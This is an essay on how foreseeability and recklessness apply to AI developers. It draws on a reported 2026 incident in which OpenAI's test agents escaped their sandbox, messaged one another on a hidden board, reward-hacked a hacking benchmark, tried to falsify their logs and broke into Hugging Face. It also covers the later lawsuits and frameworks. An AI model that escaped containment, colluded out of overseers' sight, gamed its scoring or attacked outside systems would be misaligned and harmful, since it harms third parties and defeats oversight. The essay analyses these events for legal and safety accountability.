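In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding at a nearby wharf set the oil alight, and the fire damaged the wharf and two other ships. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, decided two claims about the fire and reached opposite conclusions.

The wharf's owner lost in 1961 because the trial judge had found that the people responsible for the ship could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The owners of the damaged ships won in 1966. On the evidence in their case, a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire, and there was no good reason to discharge the oil. The wharf's owner could not safely argue that the fire was foreseeable, because its own welders would then have looked careless for continuing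 to work.

So whether a harm was "foreseeable" can depend on which evidence the parties choose to bring. It also depends on how a lawyer describes the harm. The risk of polluting the wharf was obvious from the start, but the risk of fire was not. Choi expects courts in negligence cases against AI developers to ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which favours the injured person. A developer will prefer a narrower description.

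### When experts disagree

Often one expert warns a developer of trouble and another thinks the first is exaggerating. This disagreement makes it hard to show that the developer knew of the harm in the *Model Penal Code*'s sense, because few people become practically certain of something that well-informed colleagues deny.

Doubting the critics is a weaker defence against recklessness. Suppose the factory's directors think their critics have a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and that if they are, the agent has an even chance of killing somebody. The directors are then aware of a 1 in 20 chance of a death. That chance would be below 1 in 1,000 only if they were more than 99.8% sure that the critics were wrong, which is much more confidence than most expert disputes justify.

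Somebody will warn about almost anything, so a company can't stop work for every warning. But it can ask what evidence supports each one. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch could point to the lack of flight data at such low temperatures, and their managers had no comparable evidence that the joint was safe.

Experts who disagree about the risk of a distant disaster can still agree about how current AI systems will behave. For example, two researchers may disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction but both expect an agent to cheat on a difficult test.

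Anyone judging these disputes after a disaster has the unfair advantage of knowing the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who did not know whether a flood would happen, 24% thought the city should take the precaution. Of those who were told that the city had not taken it and a flood had followed, 57% thought the city had been negligent. The best protection against this hindsight bias is a dated record of what people had seen and when.

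### Choosing not to know

A developer might try to avoid foresight by not testing. Lawyers call the crudest version of this wilful blindness, and American courts can treat it as knowledge. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

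A factory director would meet both conditions if he suspected that the agent bypasses locks and he told the testers to stop recording it, while a director who never thought about locks would meet neither. A director who considered a test but decided that it cost too much is harder to classify. If he really skipped the test because of the price, he was not trying to stay ignorant, though he may have been careless.

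Wilful blindness is also limited to facts that already exist, such as the agent's tendency to bypass locks, and does not extend to future events such as next year's injuries. A prosecutor who proves that the directors deliberately avoided learning about the bypass still has to show that they were aware of the danger to workers. This is easy to show with a factory machine, but it may be harder when the fault could lead to harm in many different ways.

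### Knowing that somebody will be hurt

The factory's directors knew almost exactly how many workers would be injured, but not which ones. Kenneth Simons, an American law professor, examined this kind of foresight in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He contrasts a person who knows that a particular act will injure somebody with a person who knows only that a large activity, such as building skyscrapers, will eventually injure somebody. The law usually treats the second person more leniently, and Simons defends this, with qualifications.

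The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* draws a similar line. It normally treats a harm as intentional if the person was substantially certain of causing it. But one of its comments recommends applying this test only where the person knew that the harm would come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of potential victims in a localised area. Without that limit, any carmaker that could predict its customers' crashes would count as injuring them intentionally. The factory's 10,000 workers are a known group on known sites, but hardly a small one, so a court could decide either way.

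Not knowing who the victim will be doesn't make someone merely reckless. A person who leaves a bomb in a crowded square doesn't know who will die, but we wouldn't call him merely reckless.

A better reason for leniency is that a company can become certain to injure someone just by running more tasks. Suppose a small workshop uses the factory's agent, with the same single safeguard, for 10,000 tasks a year. It expects 0.2 injuries a year, so it has about an 18% chance of at least one. The factory company runs 1,000 times as many tasks and is practically certain to injure people. If certainty alone separated knowledge from recklessness, the company's directors would be injuring people knowingly, while the workshop's owner, who takes the same risk on each task, would be reckless at most.

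Scale does affect whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose the second safeguard costs $50,000 a year at either site. It would prevent about 0.1 injuries at the workshop, worth $5,000, and 100 at the factory, worth $5 million. The workshop therefore has a decent reason to leave it out, while the factory does not. The directors' statistical knowledge counts against them mainly because it showed them how much harm a cheap precaution would prevent, and recklessness seems the right charge for ignoring that.

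### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents came from a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities.

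Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second describes what the three investigators learned in six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

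OpenAI's account of the months around the attack gives this record:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did or knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | In training, one tried and failed to reach the internet through a shared software service. Others began leaving messages there. | OpenAI mentions nobody noticing at the time. |
| About 26 May | Some reached the internet through a flaw in the service. | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access. |
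| 26–27 June | In ExploitGym, some gained administrator access to the service. | After an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to the test and learned of the message board. They advised that the test need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy activity made the service crash. | Responders discovered the takeover, shut the service down and blocked the known routes. |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. |
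| 8–10 July | Some found a new flaw, reached the internet again and built a new message board. | OpenAI did not detect this. |
| 11–13 July | They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. | OpenAI did not detect this either. |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a breach. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
| 19–21 July | Some took over parts of OpenAI's own systems. | An alert led OpenAI to connect its agents to the breach. It stopped the test and went public. |

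The independent report can't confirm the early part of this record. Its scope excluded the training incidents in May and OpenAI's own response, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Several readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* thought the scope far too narrow. They have a point about foresight, which depends more on what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June than on what the agents did in July.

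### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI certainly had the lowest grade of warning. It calls the agents' behaviour reward hacking, which means finding an unintended way to get a high score. It describes this as a long-standing problem that it has studied extensively, and links to its own work on the subject from a decade ago.

It is less clear how much OpenAI could have learned from other laboratories. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. But two other disclosures came too late to warn OpenAI. Anthropic did not reveal until 30 July that its models had broken into other organisations' websites during testing, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)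 reports that Meta made a similar disclosure in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI had the data to measure how often the model behind most of the attack probed its surroundings during training, but apparently did so only afterwards. When its researchers reviewed the records of a training run, they found that the model had probed more often as training went on and had sometimes been rewarded for it. Before the attack, OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on agents that wrote code for its staff, not on research tests. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI seems more likely to have failed to check for the risk than to have deliberately avoided learning about it.

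The earlier incidents are the strongest evidence. By 7 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission, use a forbidden message board and take over a shared service during the same test that OpenAI was about to restart. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, but the agents had already used more than one flaw, so it would have been reasonable to expect them to find another.

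On the public evidence, nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected the agents to attack an outside company. The agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI doesn't say that anyone noticed this at the time. However, staff had set capable hacking agents to work with safeguards off, and some staff knew that agents had escaped before. Those facts gave obvious reason to worry about what such agents might do next.

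### A rare combination of causes

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks in the test, models that kept working on a problem for a long time, and messages that misled other agents. If each were rare and independent of the others, the combination would have been very hard to foresee.

But they were not rare in this test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and the benchmark's creators have said that some may be impossible. OpenAI gave some agents far more room to reason than its products do, to measure their full ability. Agents had also been using a message board since May. These three causes reinforced one another, because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the unsolved 198, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join it.

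The number of agents made an escape even more likely. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands. Suppose there were 20,000, each with an independent 1 in 5,000 chance of escaping. OpenAI should have expected four escapes, and the chance of none would have been less than 2%. The agents were not independent, because one that found a way out could tell hundreds of others. That makes the number of escapes harder to predict, but it also makes a large number more likely.

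The details did surprise experts. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things that Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had wrong beforehand. She had expected a few agents to escape separately. She had also assumed they were trying to steal the answers, but they had already worked out how to produce them and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer might catch them. Nor had she expected agents to message each other so much, to risk failing their own tasks to help others, or to make serious attempts to falsify their own logs.

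In the LessWrong discussion, a member of the site's team reported not having predicted the details accurately, but wrote that people had predicted the general pattern long ago. An expert can have expected some agent to try to get out and still be astonished by 700 agents working together.

### Who knew what on 7 July

OpenAI writes that when it made its repairs, the existence of the message board and the significance of agents communicating with one another "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. But an internal team had seen the board in May, and on-call staff had identified it on 27 June. OpenAI as a whole was therefore much better placed to foresee the harm than the leaders in charge of its response.

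This matters most for recklessness, where a court would want to know who approved the restart and what that person had heard. If they knew that agents had taken over the service and reached the internet, they were aware of a serious risk, and the court would ask whether they reasonably believed the repairs had dealt with it. If they knew only about a crash and some patched software, they were probably negligent at most. OpenAI's report doesn't show which was the case. The company says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

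The theory of organisational drift fits part of the record. The decision on 27 June to let the test run resembles NASA's habit of recording a warning and carrying on. But on 5 July OpenAI shut the service down and began repairs within a day of the crash, whereas NASA flew for years with a joint it knew was faulty. The weakness in OpenAI's response was that staff treated the takeover as a software flaw, which they fixed before restarting the agents that had exploited it.

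A safety engineer would call the break-in an accident, because nobody at OpenAI intended it, but would add that the hazard should have been logged by June at the latest. By Krueger's reasoning, it was not an accident, because the published warnings alone would have been enough for the harm to count as foreseen.

### "Not anticipated" or foreseeable?

Around the beginning of August, the news agency AFP, in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, described the escape as "a scenario the developers had not anticipated". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the attack foreseeable.

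AFP wrote before either investigation was published, so it could not have known what happened in May and June. Its description is also too broad. OpenAI says its network controls were partly meant to prevent "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity", so its engineers had anticipated that agents might get out and had built a sandbox to stop them. They had not anticipated that the sandbox would fail in this way, or that the agents would then attack Hugging Face.

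In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still ran them in a "flawed and exploitable" test setting. The state alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years and ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports a further allegation that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them.

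By OpenAI's own account, "ignored" could fairly describe only its response on 27 June, and even then staff investigated before letting the test continue. The word poorly describes the shutdown and repairs on 5 and 6 July. The state's broader point holds, though, because a company can take a warning seriously and still restart too soon.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. It also reports the state's claim that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. No court has tested these figures.

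Even if the number is right, it may be weak evidence of foresight, because an incident is relevant only if somebody at OpenAI knew about it before the restart on 7 July. For instance, the complaint includes agents taking non-public data from Australian government websites in June, but *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the hacks that came to light after July. Escapes that nobody noticed suggest that OpenAI's monitoring was poor, which supports a claim of negligence, but they don't show that anyone foresaw the next escape. A list of the 80 incidents, with the date of each and the day OpenAI's staff learned of it, would be far more useful than the total. California complains that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

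OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour. It had published its technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the lawsuit seemed to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab".

That last point is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but does little to show that the attack was unforeseeable. If every major laboratory had already identified the problem by July, OpenAI had good reason to expect it. The reply helps OpenAI more if the other laboratories discovered the problem at about the same time, as the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta suggest.

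In a civil suit, California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about its testing, and of creating a public nuisance. According to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026), the state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. In mid-November, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported that no court had ruled on either claim.

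### The nonprofit's lawsuit and Florida's

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had sued first, filing in San Francisco on 29 September for a court order but no damages. California alleges that the harm was foreseeable, but LASST makes a stronger claim about OpenAI's state of mind. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". OpenAI said the attack was serious but called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

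The public record offers little support for either half of that allegation. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening. Wilful blindness, at least as the Supreme Court defined it in the deep-fryer case, requires deliberate steps to avoid the truth, but OpenAI's staff investigated the alerts they received. Internal messages might show something worse, such as a manager who asked not to hear about escapes. Without such evidence, LASST has a better case that OpenAI was careless than that it was wilfully blind.

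LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that prevents a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm on its own. That defense concerns who acted, so barring it doesn't establish what the company foresaw.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the Hugging Face attack, alleging that they released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company. On 28 September Florida asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. If Florida can prove that staff warned of a particular danger to users, that will be more specific evidence of foresight than a list of published papers.

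### Whether foresight will be easier to prove next time

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that a criminal case over the attack was unlikely to succeed because the company or individual "would have to be at least reckless", which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That is closer to what the *Model Penal Code* calls knowledge, since recklessness doesn't require near-certainty. The difference could decide a case like this one, where somebody might have been aware of a serious risk without being at all certain that harm would follow. Calo may still be right about the outcome, because the main federal law against hacking generally requires intentional access to a computer without permission, and proving only recklessness might not be enough.

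If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face as part of the job, the company would have been liable whether or not its directors foresaw the break-in. Weil has argued that the law treats an AI agent very differently, at least for now. Foresight therefore matters more in this case than if a person had done the hacking. Matthew Tokson, of the University of Utah, told AFP that some people want AI companies to be strictly liable when an agent breaks out, which would make foresight irrelevant here too. Others would first ask whether the company was negligent or the event was "just sort of an unavoidable accident".

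A company could once point to the lack of any precedent, but Calo said it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove that such an incident could have been anticipated "now that it's begun to happen". By 1 September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) was reporting that laboratories could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside their testing environments.

California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had announced tighter security, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this escape within minutes, whereas it had taken more than a week to detect the one in July. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If the agent had attacked another company in that time, OpenAI could not have said it had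 no warning, because it had published a report on the same danger less than four weeks earlier.

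## What could justify accepting the risk

The factory's directors knew that their agent would injure about 200 workers a year. That knowledge makes them reckless only if the risk was also unjustified. Under the *Model Penal Code*, jurors consider the purpose of a person's conduct as well as its danger, so the directors could defend themselves by explaining why they ran the agent anyway.

An AI developer could defend accepting a foreseen risk with four main arguments: that the system does enough good, that further precautions would cost too much, that the people exposed agreed to the risk, or that a less careful competitor would otherwise have gone first.

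### Enough good to outweigh the harm

Doctors prescribe medicines they know will kill a few patients, because the same medicines save many more. A developer can reason the same way about a system that finds security flaws before criminals do, even if it occasionally damages something. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits it to publishing regular Risk Reports, in which it must explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks it has found, and why.

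This argument often weighs the risk against all of a product's benefits, when it should weigh it against only the benefits lost by waiting for a safer version. Suppose a product would be worth $400 million a year to its users for ten years, but has a fault that would take engineers three months to repair. Releasing it before the repair adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $200 billion. (OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as "severe harm".) The expected harm is $200 million, far less than the total benefits of $4 billion. But waiting for the repair gives up only three months of benefits, or $100 million, so the company should wait.

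Delay can also be the worse choice. If the product prevented ten deaths a week, a three-month delay would result in about 130 more deaths, and a company that waited would need a good reason too.

The people who benefit may also not be the people who get hurt. A patient who takes a risky medicine stands to gain from it, but a worker whose arm the agent breaks gains little from the factory's profits. The company also usually estimates the benefits itself, and it has an interest in a high figure. The factory's agent earns its owner $7 million a year and does $10 million of harm, so the directors could justify running it only by pointing to benefits to others, such as customers.

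### The cost of further precautions

No company can take every precaution. The economist Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, argues that a manufacturer should make a product safer until the next improvement would cost as much as the harm it prevents. Money spent beyond that point could do more good elsewhere. Judge Hand's formula for negligence uses much the same idea.

Precautions for AI systems can require a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Five such layers would double the computing power needed to run a model, and the fifth would probably catch much less than the first.

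But developers can easily count too much as a cost. If a company delays a release and its customers buy from a rival, the rival gains the sales the company loses, and the customers still get a product, perhaps a slightly worse one. Most of the lost revenue is therefore not a loss to society, and it should count for little against somebody's injury. The engineers' time, the computing power and whatever the customers lose by waiting are real costs.

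OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It adopted them anyway, so it was evidently able to take these precautions. That doesn't prove it should have taken them before July, because a precaution that doesn't seem worthwhile when nobody expects an attack can seem worthwhile after one.

### The agreement of the people exposed

A test pilot who has read the accident reports and flies anyway can hardly complain that the manufacturer imposed the danger on her. Asking for her consent respects her right to decide which risks to take with her own life. It also provides a check on how the company weighs risks against benefits, because people who bear a risk will usually ask to share in the benefits.

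The factory's workers show how this check could work. Each has a 1 in 50 chance per year of an injury valued at $50,000, an expected loss of $1,000 a year. If the company offered each of its 10,000 workers $1,000 a year to accept the danger, it would pay them $10 million to use an agent that earns $7 million. Many workers would want more than $1,000, since most people dislike risking serious injury. The company can afford to run the agent only because it doesn't have to pay the workers for their consent.

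Consent is least useful where AI systems are most worrying, because the people at risk are often strangers to the developer. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. A developer that risks a global catastrophe could never get the necessary consent from everyone alive. Requiring everyone's consent would also forbid ordinary driving, since motorists endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. Countries deal with this by letting elected governments set the rules, but the companies wrote their voluntary frameworks themselves, without a mandate from voters.

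People also need to know what they are agreeing to. Anthropic redacts some passages from the Risk Reports it publishes. Since July 2026 it has promised to disclose that each redaction exists, to try to give a reason for it, and to show the complete text to at least 200 employees. This is more than most companies offer, but outsiders still can't consent to a danger if its description has been redacted.

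### A less careful rival would go first

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a policy of not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 replaced this with a promise that depends on what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

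The argument can be right. Suppose a careless developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 4% chance. If the careful company could take the careless one's place, the world would be safer. But it usually can't, and then both companies are building dangerous systems. If their risks are independent, the total risk is

1 − 0.90 × 0.96 = 13.6%,

compared with 10% if the careful company had stopped. To break even, it has to reduce its rival's risk from 10% to 6.25%, because 0.9375 × 0.96 = 0.90. It might do this by inventing safeguards that the rival copies, or by persuading a government to impose them. It isn't enough for the careful company to be safer than its rival.

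A careful company that keeps up with the leaders could also make them more dangerous by giving them a reason to hurry. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about a similar effect, contagion, in which one company's irresponsible practices weaken the others' incentives to be careful.

Each developer also judges for itself which developers are careless. Two companies might each estimate their own risk at 4% and the other's at 10%, when the true figure is 7% for each. Each would carry on to protect the world from the other, and the total risk would be about 13.5%, compared with zero if both had stopped.

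### Whether competition can excuse a competitor

Two drivers race through a town, and one of them kills a pedestrian. That driver can't defend himself by saying that if he had braked, the other driver would have won. Each made the street dangerous by racing, and neither can use the danger as a reason to keep going.

The *Model Penal Code* normally lets people break the law to avoid a greater evil. But someone who recklessly helped create the emergency can't use that defence against a charge that requires only recklessness. A developer that joined a race for profit, and later found that stopping alone would be dangerous, is in much the same position.

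A careful developer might answer that it is more like a driver who joins the race to get in front of the others and slow them down. That is a better excuse, but it depends on whether anyone slows down, so it would be a poor defence for a company that has raced for years without slowing anyone. Competition can explain why a decent person kept going, and it may reduce the blame. But it excuses a company only for danger it did not help create and could not reduce by stopping.

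OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

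These conditions are stricter than a general appeal to competition. If two companies both followed them honestly, they could not push each other's standards down, because neither could go below the other. But one careless developer could still lower the standard for everyone else. Five companies could also each decide that their own adjustment made no meaningful difference, even though the five adjustments together did.

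The excuse would disappear if rivals had to follow the same rule. OpenAI has since proposed shared limits, calling on leading developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, partly so that careful companies don't suffer commercially.

### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if every competitor near the frontier can make such an argument and it can't yet match their safety. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could fully replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI has automated research. Anthropic has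 made no such promise for the case where one careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the case people worry about most.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguards. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That freedom is much weaker than a promise to pause, because a company under pressure can choose not to.

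The employee who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. The employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving many people the impression that the policy was a binding promise. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a critic replies that an unconditional promise is very different from a conditional one, and that Anthropic could have written a conditional one from the start.

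The critic has the stronger argument. An unconditional promise matters most when it becomes hard to keep, and a competitor's progress is the most predictable reason it would. Still, Anthropic announced the change openly, which was better than keeping the old wording and quietly judging every safeguard adequate.

### Who decides that an AI risk is acceptable

Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once its duties apply, providers will have to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk and leaves the judgment largely to the provider.

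The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, deals with the most capable models. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory sets its own criteria for accepting a risk, including measurable tiers and a safety margin, and must justify them. It may not go ahead if the risk fails its criteria.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it follows the code, sorts models into tiers by what they can do. OpenAI sometimes assumes a model has reached a higher tier when tests can't rule it out. It also records why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes could make that reasoning out of date. The US military similarly accepts a risk only for a particular version and use of a system.

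| | Size of harm specified | Limit on its likelihood | Who accepts the risk | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, Britain | 50 deaths in one accident | 1 in 5,000 a year | The employer | A regulator can step in |
| US military | One death or $10 million for the worst category | None, but likelihood affects who must sign | An official of suitable rank | Users' representative, for greater risks |
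| AI Act, Article 9 | None | None | The provider | Only for some systems |
| EU code | Set by the developer | Set by the developer, if at all | The developer | Usually, for tests of the model |
| Anthropic | None | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Required in some cases |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | Chief executive or a delegate | Optional |

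The AI frameworks differ most from older practice in their numerical thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion. HSE's limit for industrial disasters starts at almost the same number of deaths, but HSE also states how often such a disaster may be expected. OpenAI has not published a probability at which it would refuse to accept the risk.

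Developers have a fair excuse for this, because nobody has the records needed to estimate how often an AI system will kill 50 people, and an invented figure could mislead as badly as the FAA's 1 in 100. But a limit is a decision about what people should put up with, so a company can set one before it has a good estimate. It would then have to argue that its system is within the limit, and outsiders could point out flaws in the argument.

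The AI companies do better at naming an owner. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, is responsible for "accepting any residual risks". An internal Safety Advisory Group advises the chief executive, who appoints its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board must also approve, along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to represent its public mission. This is a sensible precaution, because an executive will find that argument especially tempting. The head of an AI company may make a great deal of money from accepting a risk, while a military official who signs for one usually makes none.

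Outside review is still weak. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required review only when a report covered a highly capable model and left out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. In April 2026 Anthropic also let the Trust demand a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company will let them publish their criticisms.

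All these company frameworks focus on disasters. The broken arms at the factory would fall outside them, and the break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody. A developer could follow its framework fully and never formally accept the kind of risk its own tests have already shown.

### The release OpenAI put off

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

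A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had made a different decision about its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, and released it with stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed it as the company's first model with "Critical" hacking ability, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards for that level. It paused a good deal of work in August but continued some Astra training, and it set out the safeguards when it announced the rating.

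The two decisions are easier to reconcile than they look. A company can limit the danger of a skilled hacking tool by restricting who uses it and choosing which requests it refuses. But choosing trustworthy users helps much less if a model exceeds its instructions, because any user may set off the problem while doing ordinary work.

In the GPT-6.1 decision, OpenAI postponed a product despite having strong rivals, which counts against the claim that competition makes it impossible to wait. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so it had less to lose by waiting than a company with nothing to offer. The Hugging Face affair had also just happened, and a second incident of that kind would have been very hard to defend. One postponement under those conditions doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a rival were well ahead.

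Declining the risk also creates a record. OpenAI now knows that at least one version of this model oversteps its authority. If the company releases a later version that does the same, it can't claim that it hadn't seen the problem or that it couldn't have waited.

### What the Ford Pinto memo covered

Companies have long feared that a written record of a risk will be used against them, and the Ford Pinto is the usual example. In the popular account, Ford calculated that compensating burned customers would be cheaper than an $11 repair to the Pinto's fuel tank, so it didn't make the repair. MacCoun repeats a version of this story in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*.

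There was a memo, but it was about something else. Two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, wrote it in 1973, and Ford sent it to the federal road-safety agency, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks in cars that roll over. The calculation covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks, a year's sales by the whole American industry:

| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
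| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The $200,000 value for a life came from the agency itself. The memo did not estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits, and it did not deal with the Pinto's main weakness, a tank that could burst when another car hit it from behind. The law professor Gary Schwartz later set out many of these corrections in an article on the "myth" of the Pinto case.

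The memo is still open to criticism as an argument about safety. The change would have been worth its cost if a life were valued at about $690,000, and regulators now use values many times higher. Even on Ford's own figures, the cost was less than three times the benefit, so Ford might have struggled to justify rejecting the change under the British test of gross disproportion.

### The two Pinto trials

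In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The judge reduced the punitive award to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld that figure in 1981.

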